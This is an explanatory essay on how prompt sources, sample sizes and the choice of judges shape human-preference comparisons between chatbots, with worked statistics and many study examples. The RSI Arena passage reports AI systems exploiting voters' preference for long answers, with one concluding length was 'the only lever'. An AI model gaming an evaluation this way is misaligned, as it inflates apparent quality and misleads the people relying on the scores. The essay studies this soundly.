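|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data took the model from losing heavily to Llama to drawing with it. The first 30% of arena data added 19 points, and the next 40% added 7. MMLU scores stayed roughly flat, which Singh and colleagues took as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. They argue that companies that receive more arena data, partly through private tests of unreleased models, therefore have an unfair advantage.

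The paper claimed a 112% performance gain, which is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, objected that the experiment didn't represent the live site because it used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge instead of human voters. This is a fair objection to the number, since the judge, GPT-4o, may reward things that human voters care less about, and nobody has shown that the same training would double a model's win rate among them. But the experiment is still good evidence that training on data from the test's source can greatly improve a model's performance, at least as measured by one judge.

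Why the model improved is less clear. The arena examples contained answers as well as prompts, so the model may have learned a style of answer that GPT-4o tends to favor. Training on arena prompts with answers from Cohere's usual sources would have helped show whether the prompts or the answers caused the gain. MMLU is also a weak check on whether the gain is specific to the arena, because it mostly measures knowledge. A model could become much better at all kinds of conversation without scoring higher on it. A second set of open-ended prompts from a different source would have been a better check.

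A more recent study, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used human voters. Ten AI systems each fine-tuned a copy of the same NVIDIA model, and visitors to a conference and a website voted on the results. Each system then received the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its own model, with the questions, both answers and the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise an even chance of winning a vote to 54%. Scores on standard tests barely changed.

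This resembles Cohere's result. However, Huang and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the systems also had extra time and computing power, and the second round had different voters and questions. Some systems also seem to have learned more about which answers voters reward than about which questions they ask. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The median answer from the model with the largest gain grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model's estimated chance of beating NVIDIA's version rose from 23% to 45%, even after adjusting for length and formatting.

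### When the source decides the winner

The source of the prompts matters most when the two models have different strengths or habits. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed how the user asked. GPT-5.1 rewrote 200 problems from two coding tests for four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Language models then judged the answers from each user's point of view, though a correct program always beat an incorrect one.

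In one coding test, judges compared answers from GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from a beginner's point of view. GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the original prompts, but 77% with prompts rewritten for the beginner. It won 6% with neutral paraphrases, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.1 tends to give a brief solution unless the prompt calls for more, while the smaller model explains at length like a tutor. The original prompts therefore suited the smaller model's habits, at least when judges had a beginner in mind.

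The rewriting had much less effect on a comparison between two Qwen models of different sizes, which presumably behave more similarly. The larger model's win rate was 54% with either wording for the beginner, and rose from 38% to 54% for the advanced developer. But because the two models were close, the 16-point rise still changed the winner.

These results come with a large caveat. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the model judges on the original prompts but agreed less on a small sample of the rewritten ones, and Itzhak and colleagues call the second comparison inconclusive. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts on which it did so well, and it was one of the judges. The trends were similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts instead.

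A change in the prompts is also more likely to change the winner when the models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both versions of GPT-4. Almost any change in the prompts could reorder models that close. InstructGPT, by contrast, won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3. If half the test prompts had come from a different source, it would have fallen below 50% overall only if it had won fewer than 15% of the comparisons on those prompts.

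Broad training data should make a model's win rate depend less on the source of the test prompts, because the win rate will vary less across types of prompt. The poor results of FLAN and T0 on customers' prompts are consistent with this, but none of these experiments varied breadth alone. LIMA's training data is comparatively narrow. LIMA's large lead over Alpaca 65B could persist even if the mix of test prompts changed considerably, but its small lead over DaVinci003 might not.

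### When matching prompts are the right ones

Developers can reasonably reply that if they train a chatbot on the kinds of request people really make, they should test it on those kinds too. Geng and colleagues argue that the conversational prompts in the Koala set are closer than Alpaca's to how people would use such a chatbot, so the result on them is more informative. Dominguez-Olmedo similarly asks why developers who want to satisfy people shouldn't train on as much preference data as they can get.

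The reply is right if the question is which chatbot a certain group of users will prefer. The shares in the formula should then be those of the target population, meaning the real requests the result is supposed to describe. A model that does well on common requests because it was trained on similar ones is still better for the people who make those requests.

But real users differ in what they ask for. Among the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement. Among the questions in the first round of *RSI Arena*, many of them from visitors to a machine-learning conference, only 7% asked for writing. The categories aren't identical, but the difference is large enough to affect win rates. A model that wins 65% of comparisons on writing and 45% on everything else would win 54% overall with the OpenAI customers' share of writing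 prompts and 46% with *RSI Arena*'s.

A company's own logs are also biased because people adapt to the product they use. InstructGPT's customers wrote instructions partly because InstructGPT could follow them. People whom the product served badly may also have stopped using it, and their requests will be missing from later logs. For instance, a vendor that tests a clinical chatbot on its own users' questions learns most about how well the chatbot serves its current users.

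Test prompts that match the training data are harder to defend when developers claim that their training method is better, because the rival model should have been trained on similar prompts too. Koala's method was the choice of data, so a good match with real requests is part of what its researchers were recommending. LIMA's developers, however, were claiming that a model needs few examples. If LIMA beat Alpaca 65B partly because its training examples resembled the test prompts, the win is weaker evidence for that claim.

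Giving every model the same preparation can make such comparisons fairer. Dominguez-Olmedo proposes that Chatbot Arena release all its data so that every developer can train on it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes training each model briefly on the test's type of task before scoring it. Model rankings on two sets of maths problems differed at first but became much more similar after this training. Developers can do this only with models they can train, which usually excludes a competitor's commercial chatbot. LIMA's developers could have done something similar with Alpaca 65B, since they had trained it themselves.

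A cheaper option is to report results separately for prompts from the same source as the training data and prompts from elsewhere. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) does this for a new training method, with one test on held-out prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and two on outside sets. However, the first test compares the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers, while the other two compare them with answers from versions of GPT-4, so the difference between the win rates doesn't measure how much familiar prompts help. To measure that, developers need to keep the models and annotators the same and change only the prompts, as OpenAI did when it tested InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3.

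## Drawing, sealing and sizing a prompt set

Developers can avoid most of these problems while building the test set, but few of them afterwards. The order of the steps matters because any choice made after seeing the models' answers can favour one model.

### From a target population to a list of prompts

Developers should first write down the target population, including whose requests it covers, in which languages and from which period. "Requests that adults in Britain typed to a general-purpose chatbot in autumn 2026" is precise enough to settle most later questions. Without a written definition, the team can defend almost any mix of prompts, including one that happens to suit its model. Readers should look for a sentence saying whose requests the prompts represent, which labels like "diverse" or "high-quality" don't tell them.

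Some teams aim to cover many abilities instead. For the human evaluations in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta listed abilities and their subcategories, then collected about 7,000 prompts spread evenly over the subcategories. About 10% were easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. Such a set is good for finding a model's weak points, but real requests don't come in those proportions, so an overall win rate on it wouldn't estimate what users prefer.

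The next step is to choose a source that fits the population. A company's own logs fit best if the population is its current users. A team without logs can use a public collection of real prompts or pay outsiders to write some. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes hiring professional script writers with backgrounds in novels, education and copywriting, after a paid trial. Hiring outsiders avoids the shared assumptions that Zhou and colleagues found between LIMA's two groups of prompt writers, but outsiders still have to imagine what people ask.

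When a team draws prompts from a log, a few heavy users can make up a large share of the sample. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) filtered WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and removed 3,099 internet addresses that had an extreme number of conversations or looked like shared networks. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 21% of the conversations, so a random draw of 300 conversations from the unfiltered data would include about 63 from those addresses.

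A team can draw users at random and then take one prompt from each, so that the result describes the average user. To describe the average request instead, the team can weight each prompt by how many requests its writer sent. A careful team also reports the number of users as well as the number of prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Duplicates cause two problems. A test prompt that also appears in the training data is leakage, and a prompt that appears many times in the test set counts many times in the result. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports an extreme case of the second problem in a random sample of 26,958 WildChat conversations. Of these, 4,335 were variations on one viral recipe for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Another 1,654 shared an opening line and probably came from an automated agent in a group chat for the game Blockman Go.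 These two groups made up 22% of the sample.

A filter for exact copies would miss many of these because the wording varied. Whether to remove them depends on the target population. Potts and Sudhof see no single right answer, since both groups reflect real use of the service. They left both groups out of most of their analyses. A study of what people type should probably exclude the automated agent, but a company that sells access to automated agents might keep it.

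To keep copies of training data out of the test set, developers have used text filters, as in Koala, or split the data by customer, as in InstructGPT. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that filters for overlapping text can't exclude paraphrases. It is also useful to test only on prompts that people sent after the training data of every model in the comparison ends. The models can't have trained on those messages, though they may have trained on earlier ones that asked the same questions. To judge these precautions, readers need the dates of the prompts, the filter's threshold and the number of prompts it removed.

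Some prompts in any log are unusable because they are garbled, refer to a missing attachment or contain someone's personal details. The team should write its exclusion rules and apply them before generating any answers. Otherwise the exclusions may favour its own model, which could have happened when LIMA's developers discarded 20 prompts. The team also needs a rule for prompts that the annotators won't be able to judge, because dropping them narrows the population. In the published paper, the number of prompts drawn, minus the number excluded under each rule, should equal the number judged.

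### Public sets of real prompts

WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The version that Potts and Sudhof used has 3.2 million conversations from April 2023 to August 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected through Chatbot Arena and a public Vicuna demo. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people phrase requests, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M includes little information about its users. ShareGPT, a smaller set, contains ChatGPT conversations that users shared online.

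WildChat's users agreed to share their chats, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) questions how many read or understood the agreement. Some typed personal and sensitive information, which remains in the data although the creators removed direct identifiers. Anyone who reuses these prompts should screen them before showing them to crowdworkers or sending them to a rival's chatbot.

These users also chose a site that mostly attracts people who already know about AI. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a random sample of people who used Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in 2024. The table gives the share of conversations on some topics among people active on ten days or fewer.

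| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Differences this large can change which of two closely matched models wins. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it was attached to a search engine and about half or more of its conversations were simple factual lookups.

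Public prompt sets also go out of date. In the WildChat conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, which end in August 2024, the share of requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55%. On Copilot, they found that individual users changed little, so such shifts came mainly from new users with different habits. An old sample therefore leaves out many of the people who use chatbots now. In the version of WildChat that Potts and Sudhof used, the newest model is GPT-4.1-mini, and people had little reason to ask it for things it couldn't do.

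The longer a set has been public, the more likely it is that models have trained on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences for training chatbots, took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, so a model trained on that collection has trained on some of WildChat's prompts even if its developers never downloaded WildChat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other indirect routes, including translations and paraphrases of test questions and web pages that discuss them.

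*AI Fiction in the Wild* still describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset of its kind. A team can avoid most of the contamination by using WildChat only to estimate how common each type of request is. It can then adjust these proportions for the tilt towards expert users and collect new prompts to match them.

### Keeping the prompts from the modelling team

Once the list is final, the people who train the model shouldn't see it. Otherwise they may add training examples that resemble the test prompts, even without intending to. The Llama 3 paper states that Meta's modelling teams had no access to the human-evaluation prompts, to prevent accidental contamination or overfitting (tuning a model so closely to particular prompts that it does worse on others). This was an improvement on LIMA, where the people who wrote the training examples had been in significant contact with those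 who wrote the test prompts.

Even when the prompts are hidden, developers can learn from the results. Meta's researchers found that tone, structure and length strongly influenced annotators' verdicts, and wrote that they were optimising for these factors in training. That may well make a better chatbot, but a team that repeatedly tests versions of its model on the same hidden prompts and keeps the one that scores best is still fitting the model to the test.

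Picking the best of several versions by their scores on the test prompts can produce a sizeable gain by chance alone. Suppose a team has ten versions that would each win exactly half the time against a rival, and tests each on 300 prompts. If the ten results vary independently, the best will show a win rate of about 54% on average. If the versions share the same prompts, their results would be partly correlated, so the gain would be smaller. The team should choose between versions on a separate development set and use the sealed set once, on the final model.

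Someone outside the modelling team should hold the file. They can publish a cryptographic hash of it (a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a prompt) and release the prompts after the test so others can check them. They should send the prompts to a rival's commercial chatbot only at the end, because the rival may keep a copy. Readers have to take much of this on trust, but the team can at least report in its paper who held the prompts, when it first used them and how many versions it tested.

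*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a model that researches a topic and writes a report, is more specific than most papers about keeping test material out of training. It states that the team never used the test questions, grading criteria or reference materials to create training data, compute rewards or update the model. Calling a test set "held out" is less informative, because it might mean just that the team removed exact copies from the training data.

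### Results by type, and a crossed design

A single overall figure applies only to the mix of prompts used in the study. If the developers publish results for each type of prompt, readers can recalculate the total for their own mix. In Meta's results, for example, annotators preferred the largest Llama 3 model to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English prompts but preferred Claude on coding and reasoning, so the overall result depends on the share of each type.

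Developers should also report results by prompt source, and compare the models on the other model's home prompts as well as their own model's. A model's home prompts come from its users or from the same source as its training prompts. A crossed design uses model A's home prompts, model B's home prompts, and prompts from a third source that is home to neither. Both models answer every prompt, and the same annotators judge all the answers in random order.

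The table shows model A's win difference in three imaginary studies, with 300 prompts from each source.

| Source of prompts | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's home | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| B's home | +16 | −14 | −2 |
| Third source | +18 | +3 | −12 |

A developer of model A who used only home prompts would report +20 in every case. That would be fair in the first study, where A leads by about as much on every source. In the second, each model wins on its home prompts, and the two are nearly level on the third source. Half the gap between the two home results gives a rough estimate of the home advantage (17 points), and their average gives a rough estimate of A's lead without it (+3). In the third study, the home results average +9, but A loses clearly on the third source. The home results therefore don't predict results on other prompts, and which model comes out ahead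 depends on which source is closest to the target population.

Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the gap between two of them has a margin of about 14. The differences within the first study are therefore within the noise, but the 34-point gap in the second is real. A may have done better on its home prompts because it trained on similar ones, or because they include more coding, which A is better at. Breaking down each row by type of prompt would help separate these explanations.

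The Koala team's two test sets covered the two home rows but no third source. *Llama 2* (2023) gives another precedent, this time for multi-turn conversations. The user's later messages respond to the chatbot's earlier answers, so the choice of chatbot affects the prompts. Meta had annotators write some conversations with ChatGPT, some with Llama 2-Chat, some by alternating between the two, and some by continuing from the better answer each time. Meta intended this mix to make the comparison fairer, and separate results for the four methods would have shown whether the choice of method affected the outcome.

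A commercial rival's home source may be unknown. If the rival is an OpenAI model, prompts from WildChat are a reasonable substitute because people wrote them to OpenAI's models. For the same reason, WildChat would be a poor choice as the third source.

### How far off a sample of 300 can be

If a team drew another 300 prompts from the same source, the result would be a little different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, which makes it possible to calculate how much results vary between samples. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the result for the whole population. For a rate *p* on *n* independent prompts with one verdict each, it is

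standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

LIMA's win-or-tie rate of 43% against GPT-4 has a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57/300), or 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 43% ± 5.6 points.

For a win difference, the formula is

standard error = √((*W* + *L* − (*W* − *L*)²)/*n*)

With 18% wins and 57% losses, the standard error is √((0.75 − 0.152)/300), or about 4.5 points, so LIMA's −39 against GPT-4 has a margin of about ±8.7. LIMA clearly lost to GPT-4 and Claude, and it led Alpaca 65B by 27 ± 10. But its scores against DaVinci003 and Bard were +9 ± 10.0 and −9 ± 9.7. Both intervals include zero, so on the human verdicts alone, LIMA's order relative to these two models could be due to chance.

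Developers can do the calculation in reverse to choose the number of prompts. They need to decide the smallest lead they want to detect and how often they want to detect it if it exists. This probability is the study's power, and 80% is a common choice. For a win rate compared with 50%, the number of decided comparisons is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(lead)²

where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict when the models are nearly level. To tell 55% from 50%, this gives about 780. If a quarter of comparisons are ties, the team needs about 1,040 prompts to get that many decided ones. With only 300 decided comparisons, it would detect a true win rate of 55% about four times in ten, and the win rate would have to be about 58% for it to have 80% power.

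Miller works through a different example, in which each model gets its own score on each question, and finds that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. He recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

Few studies are that large. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from language-research conferences in which people judged longer pieces of generated text. The median sample was 170 items, which gives a margin of error of about ±7.5 points for a win rate near 50%. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported any statistical measure such as a confidence interval. Samples used to be smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that 69% of the comparisons it reviewed from a 2019 conference used 100 items or fewer.

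Recent model papers vary just as much. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes human comparisons on 800 samples in three subsets, with about 65 annotators in each round, and counts a tie as half a win. With one verdict per sample, the margin of error would be at most ±3.5 points overall, and about ±6 for each subset if the subsets were the same size. The human test in *DEEPRUBRIC* has only 30 pairs of reports. On factual support, the new model won 15, tied 8 and lost 7, for a win difference of +27 ± 29 points. This result is uninformative, even though the paper's automatic tests were carefully sealed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares answers to 50 prompts from each of three sources, and states that this check was not designed to have statistical power.

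These margins are valid only if the prompts are independent. When several prompts come from the same user, the verdicts on them tend to favour the same model, so each prompt adds less information. Miller found that on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores the grouping. If a chatbot study uses 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 users, and verdicts on the same user's prompts have a correlation of 0.2, the sample contains as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107 independent prompts. The standard error of a win rate near 50% then rises from 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points.

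### More prompts or more judgments

A team that can pay for 300 judgments could collect one on each of 300 prompts, or three on each of 100. The better choice depends on why verdicts vary. Some of the variation is between prompts, because one model is better at some requests than at others. The rest is between judgments of the same prompt, because people disagree. With *n* prompts and *k* judgments on each,

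(standard error)² = (variance between prompts)/*n* + (variance between judgments)/(*n* × *k*)

Suppose these variances are 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to the 0.25 for an even contest.

| Prompts | Judgments on each | Total judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 3.9 points |
| 180 | 3 | 540 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.2 points |

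More judgments on the same prompt reduce only the second kind of variation, but more prompts reduce both. Even an unlimited number of judgments on 100 prompts would be less precise than one judgment on each of 300. Repeat judgments are still useful for measuring inter-annotator agreement, which a team can do on a subset of prompts. They also make sense if suitable prompts are scarce, as they may be in a specialist field. The team should then generate fresh answers for each judgment, so that one unlucky answer doesn't affect all the verdicts on a prompt.

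*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but mostly for measures of how closely a model's ratings match people's. These measures require a good estimate of what people think about each item. Using simulated ratings modelled on real data, such as judgments of how toxic a comment is, the study found that collecting up to 100 ratings per item on fewer items can be better. More items helped most on the measure closest to a win rate, called Wins.

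The formula also assumes that the annotators' tastes average out, which they can't with only a few annotators. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a test in which three people rated the emojis that language models had added to sentences. Leaving out one annotator put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put it last. It calculates that with three annotators, no number of sentences would make the ranking reliable by the usual standard, while 27 annotators would be enough with the existing 290 sentences. Emojis are probably more a matter of taste than most chatbot answers, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If annotators' individual win rates for a model differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of three adds 10/√3 = 5.8 points of standard error, however many prompts they judge.

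### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes what would happen with more prompts drawn in the same way from the same source. For LIMA, that means more prompts by Group B and more hand-picked questions from AskReddit. With 3,000 such prompts, the margin on its 43% would shrink from ±5.6 to ±1.8 points, but the result would be no closer to the rate for real users' requests. If the choice of source had shifted the rate by five points, the larger study would have the same five-point bias and a narrower interval.

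The Islamic ethics test by Sencar and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. The new model won 51% of comparisons overall, but between 33% and 80% depending on which of the three scholars wrote the prompts. Treating the 450 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 points. But for predicting the result on a fourth scholar's prompts, the relevant sample is the three writers, and the standard error of their average is about 15 points. A team that wants its result to hold for new writers therefore needs many writers, even if each contributes only a few prompts.

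## Staff, crowdworkers or experts as judges

After choosing the prompts, developers have to decide who will judge the answers. They can judge the answers themselves, as in Self-Instruct and Alpaca. They can also pay crowdworkers, as in LIMA's main comparison, or hire professionals in the subject, as in GDPval.

In-house annotators are easy to organise, and they understand what the team is trying to measure. People who build chatbots can also usually spot a bug in a program or a muddled explanation of machine learning. But they want their own model to win, and they ask a chatbot for different things than most users do.

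Crowdworkers usually gain nothing from either model winning, and they are closer to the general public than chatbot developers are. They are still an unusual group. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a method for making chatbots safer, accepted only workers who had completed at least 5,000 approved tasks. Developers often pay by the task, which rewards quick decisions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that Anthropic's researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, although they could have checked a link by clicking on it.

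Experts can catch mistakes that sound right to lay people. According to *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay people can find a chatbot's medical advice persuasive and satisfactory even when physicians rate its accuracy as low. However, experts may have a stake in the results if the chatbot could take over part of their work, and they resemble its users only when those users are also experts.

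The cost of a verdict depends on reading time as well as hourly pay. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid judges, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 two-part questions, or about $35 an hour. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five people with advanced degrees $31 an hour. They ranked three long research reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes. Each ranking gives three pairwise verdicts, so a verdict cost about $8, compared with $1 in the 2023 study. Senior professionals cost even more. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) had a median of ten years' experience and could spend up to 20 minutes on each evaluation. At that limit, their 1,530 pairwise verdicts would take 510 hours.

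### When the judges helped to make the model

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop developers from recognising their own model. LIMA's developers wrote 200 of its training answers in a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it. LIMA's advice to the parent of the bright six-year-old opens the same way, by complimenting the child. A developer who had written dozens of such openings could make a good guess at which answer was LIMA's. Even a developer who didn't recognise it might sincerely prefer it, because they had chosen that style as the right one for an assistant.

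Outside contractors can have the same problem if they supplied the training data. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT and ranked its outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts what annotators will prefer, and then trained InstructGPT to score well on it. The same contractors judged the finished models, so they were comparing GPT-3 with a model that OpenAI had trained to suit their own preferences. They had also passed OpenAI's screening test and could ask its researchers questions in a shared chat room, so they had probably absorbed some of the company's idea of a good answer.

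Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers because they reflected the contractors' own habits. They hired a second group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group ranked the models much as the first had, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. InstructGPT's large win therefore can't have come mainly from contractors favoring their own habits.

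The researchers also estimated how much of what a reward model learns is specific to the people whose preferences it is trained on. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the fifth group. Guessing would give 50%, so most of what the models had learned also applied to new people.

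Both checks are limited because the held-out annotators came from the same two vendors and presumably worked from the same instructions, so a bias in the instructions would have affected both groups. Neither group had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may have wanted something different from what an annotator inferred. Voters in an arena avoid this problem by judging answers to their own questions.

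People who help train a model don't always favour it. In the Islamic ethics test by Sencar and colleagues, Leader 1's team had supplied the most training prompts, but Leader 1 gave the new model the fewest wins. The model's win rate with Leader 1 averaged 35% across the three prompt sets, compared with 58% and 61% with the other two leaders. A developer can't predict the direction of the bias well enough to correct for it, so adding outside judges is safer.

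### LIMA's agreement figures

In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues judged a small part of the main comparison themselves to see how well the different judges agreed. They, the crowdworkers and GPT-4 all judged the same 50 pairs of answers. The researchers scored each pair of judges with "tie-discounted accuracy", which gives one point if both reach the same verdict, half a point if exactly one calls a tie, and nothing if they prefer different answers.

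| Judges compared | Agreement | Equivalent points out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker and crowdworker | 82% | 41 |
| Crowdworker and author | 81% | 40.5 |
| Author and author | 78% | 39 |
| Crowdworker and GPT-4 | 78% | 39 |
| Author and GPT-4 | 79% | 39.5 |

These figures sound high partly because the scoring is generous, giving half credit when only one of two judges calls a tie. Two judges who chose at random, each picking A 40% of the time, a tie 20% and B 40%, would give the same verdict in 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 36% of cases. Exactly one would call a tie in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, adding 16 points and bringing their agreement score to 52%. The actual split in LIMA's study was similar, with ties averaging 23% of verdicts across the five rivals.

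An annotator who always calls a tie does even better. Against someone with the same 40/20/40 split, that annotator earns a full point 20% of the time and half a point otherwise, for a score of 60%. So the 82% is well above what careless judges would get, but the informative part is the gap between 52% and 82%.

The sample is too small to rank the judges. The gap between 82% and 78% is two points out of 50, so two comparisons could account for it. With 50 items, each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on how many comparisons scored half a point. A study using separate samples would need between 600 and 1,600 items in each to distinguish 78% from 82% reliably.

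These figures also cannot rule out that the authors favoured LIMA. Suppose an author judged five of the 50 pairs to be wins for LIMA when an impartial judge would have called them ties. LIMA's win difference on the shared items would rise by 10 percentage points. But each changed verdict alters the agreement score on that pair by only half a point, so agreement with a crowdworker would fall by at most five percentage points, and might not fall at all. Publishing LIMA's win rate on the 50 items separately for authors and crowdworkers would have been a more direct check.

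### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

The rule for ties can change an agreement rate more than the choice of judges does. In the MT-Bench study, 58 outside judges, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the first part of each question, two judges agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as its own verdict, and 81% when Zheng and colleagues left out ties. Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed 55.0% of the time if cases where one expert chose a tie and the other had a preference counted as disagreement, and 82.9% if those cases got half credit. But half credit could have raised the rate to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement had involved one tie, so the researchers must have used a more generous rule or a different set of verdicts.

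Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. In the MT-Bench study, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human judges agreed on about 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and on nearly all comparisons when one model was much better. The Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Those workers often chose between answers from similar models, or even from the same model, so the low agreement doesn't show that they were less careful than LIMA's.

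Many studies therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers compared answers on two kinds of question. They agreed 69.3% and 77.2% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.25 and 0.30. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 59% and 67%, which can happen when most verdicts go the same way. For LIMA's scores, the kappa is 0.63 between two crowdworkers and 0.54 between two authors if chance agreement is 52%.

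### When crowdworkers reward style

Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures whether the judges are right. Suppose 90% of crowdworkers prefer a confident but wrong answer to a dull but correct one. Two crowdworkers will then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, the same figure as in LIMA's study (though this example has no ties), but each will choose the better answer only 10% of the time. If experts independently get the comparison right 75% of the time, two of them will agree only 62.5% of the time, even though they are far more accurate than the crowdworkers.

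In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, as the makers of several chatbots had done, to see how close a cheap copy could get. They then had 71 crowdworkers compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

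The researchers then gave the models tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 20% before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The copies didn't improve on the coding and general-knowledge tests either. But their style became much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the fully trained copy also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA. In one example, where both models explained how one machine-learning method improves on another, the copy's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

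Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. I think this is probably right, but the factual tests used different questions from those the crowdworkers saw, so the study didn't measure how many errors they missed. The researchers also suspect that conversational training itself conflicts with tests like Natural Questions, so some of the drop may come from the form of the answers. The 70% figure includes ties as well as wins. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, each side would have won 30%, and the models would be level.

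The choice of judges also affected the prompt set. Because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge coding and non-English prompts, the researchers removed them, as the Koala team, which included some of the same people, had done. Coding made up about 16% of the prompts in the copies' training data. If the test had included the same share, and the copies had matched or beaten ChatGPT on only 30% of coding prompts, their overall figure would have fallen from 70% to about 64% (0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 30%). Using crowdworkers therefore excluded prompts on which a copy was likely to do badly and made errors on the remaining prompts harder to catch.

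### Putting the same work before both groups

Machine translation is the clearest comparison, because its researchers argued about who should judge for years before chatbots became popular. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers and professional translators to rate the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. The translations came from the best systems in a 2020 contest and from human translators, and the judges didn't know which were which.

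For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten. The crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh, with a machine translation first. For English to German, the professionals ranked the three human translations at the top, while the crowdworkers ranked one of them fifth. The crowdworkers' average scores for the German translations also varied less, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. The professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowdworkers one, so noise may explain part of the difference. But a separate group of professionals, who marked every error they found, also ranked all the human translations at the top.

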